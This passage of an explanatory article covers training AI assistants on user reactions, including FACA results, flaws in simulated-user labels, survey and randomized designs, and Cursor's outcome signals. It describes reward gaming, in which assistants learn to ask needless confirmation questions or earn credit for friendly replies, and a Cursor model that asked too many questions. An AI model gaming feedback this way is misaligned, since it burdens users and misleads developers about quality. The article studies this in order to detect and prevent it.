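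Zhao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on airline and retail customer service, with three runs for each method and simulated users throughout. Compared with training on outcomes alone, the average success rate on nine sets of tasks from the τ-bench family rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

The researchers altered the reaction signal in single experiments with the smaller model to check that the content of the reactions mattered.

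| Reaction signal | All nine sets | Two telecom sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcomes only) | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Correct | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Random plus or minus | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Applied to the wrong turn | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Reversed | 15.1% | 17.1% |

The random version removed the gain, so the benefit didn't come just from giving different turns different amounts of credit.

Most of the gain came from the two telecom sets, where users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened. Without these sets, the average gain falls to about 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one. The smaller model's success rate also fell from 52.2% to 43.8% on one retail set, and the larger model's fell from 69.0% to 62.3% on another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions help when they reveal the result of the previous step. In telecom, a user who writes "it says 2G only"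 is reporting what the phone shows, but a customer who confirms a booking change can't see whether the assistant entered it correctly.

FACA also relied on labels that a developer with real logs wouldn't have. The simulated user wrote a private label, such as "confirm", with each message, and FACA used the label instead of interpreting the words. The simulated user was instructed to choose "confirm" when agreeing with "the right proposed action" and to challenge wrong proposals, so the label includes some judgment of whether the proposal was right, based on the user's full goal. A real user may say "yes" without having read the proposal.

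The outcome check also has a gap when every attempt in a training group fails, which happened in 27.6% of the smaller model's groups and 20.0% of the larger model's. The outcome term is then zero for every attempt, so the reactions determine which failures are reinforced, and a confirmed failure can receive positive credit. A developer could avoid this by ignoring positive reactions in these groups, but that would also discard some useful information about attempts that came close.

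In another run with the smaller model, confirmations rose from 26.5% of user reactions in the first third of training to 37.2% in the last. The assistant may have made better proposals or just asked for confirmation more often, and the counts are consistent with both. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding users' answers to requests for information can encourage unnecessary questions, and the same risk applies to confirmations.

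Limiting the weight of the reactions therefore gives only partial protection. Han and colleagues also combined hearts with other rewards at Meta, but those rewards came from models trained on annotators' judgments and safety data. A program that checks whether the booking has changed is less likely than those models to reward a friendly goodbye.

### Asking users and varying the response

Most conversations have no database to check, so developers have to find other evidence. The most direct way is to ask users for a verdict separately from permission. If the assistant asks "Does this letter sound right, and shall I send it?", a "yes" could answer either question. If it asks only whether the letter sounds right, and a separate button sends it, the two answers stay separate. The robot-teaching experiments described earlier support this, since people used the reward channel less for encouragement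 once they had another way to express it.

A short survey should also let users say that they don't know, as Kuaishou's does. A user who hasn't run the code they were given can't judge it yet. The developer could ask again after they have run it.

Asking users for a rating after every response would be tiresome, so it makes sense to ask where their ordinary replies are least informative. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the type of feedback expected to provide the most information, taking into account the burden on the person. With the rates in the earlier example, an honest rating provides about 12 times as much information as knowing whether the user said "ok" after the full answer, and about 29 times as much after the confirmation question. A developer with a limited number of surveys might therefore use more of them after questions.

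Surveys still don't show what caused a difference in replies. Users who receive confirmation questions may have harder tasks or more patience than users who receive full answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, which applies methods from causal research to reward models, argues for targeted interventions because observational data are inherently limited. For replies, a suitable intervention is to randomly vary the format users receive.

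For example, the assistant could give half of its users a shortened report and the other half the same report followed by "Would you like a version for your manager?" Suppose 20% of the first group and 45% of the second reply "ok" or "yes", and 12% of each group later correct the report. The offer has then raised the rate of positive replies by 25 percentage points, with no sign that the report itself was better. A survey of both groups would also provide the separate rates used in the affine correction.

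The same experiment can compare asking first with doing the work straight away, as long as both are acceptable. An assistant can safely shorten a copy of a report without asking, but it shouldn't delete files without permission just to see how users react.

### What happens afterwards

Later behaviour can show whether a result was useful even if the user never comments on it. Jackson and colleagues measured two such outcomes when they compared versions of Cursor's coding model on users' real work. After the model was trained on user feedback, its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. These improvements are modest, but the fact that both measures improved makes it less likely that users had merely stopped complaining.

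Whether an edit stays in the code is imperfect evidence of its quality, because a programmer may keep a poor solution that works well enough or delete a good one because the plan changed. How much the user rewrites the letter before sending it is probably better evidence than an "ok", though some people rewrite everything. A developer can reduce these problems by comparing similar tasks and looking at several outcomes together.

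A user who comes back the next day may like the assistant or may still be trying to repair the same spreadsheet. The new request can show which, and a corrected version of the earlier request is a fairly clear sign of failure. These repeats can also help estimate how often users say "ok" after a failure. If 400 sessions are followed by a corrected request and 60 of them ended with "ok", the rate is 15%. This leaves out people who gave up and did not return, who may have said "ok" at a different rate.

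Waiting for outcomes slows down training. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback to become less frequent as tasks get longer, but also clearer, because the user will be judging a complete result. A developer could assign provisional labels based on early replies and replace them once later outcomes are known, so that an "ok" isn't still counted as a success after the user has reported the same fault again.

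### Checking for unnecessary questions

Even a corrected reward may gradually teach the assistant to ask more questions that users answer with "ok". Developers can't detect this by counting positive replies, because those increase along with the questions. Cursor tracked how often its model edited code, which is how it noticed the model was asking too many questions. Other developers could make a similar check before each release.

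A developer can keep a fixed set of requests out of training and count how often each new version of the assistant asks for confirmation. Half of the requests should leave nothing to decide, such as shortening a copy of a report to one page, and half should need permission, such as deleting files. If the assistant asks more often about the report but no more often about the files, its new questions are mostly unnecessary. If it asks less often about the files, the developer may have discouraged questions too strongly.

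The set has to be large enough to detect a gradual change. A rise in the rate of unnecessary questions from 4% to 8% could still be chance with 250 requests per version, but it would be clear with 1,000. The developer should also compare each version with the original, because a rise of half a percentage point per release is easy to miss. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, such a rise would add up to more than two points in a day.
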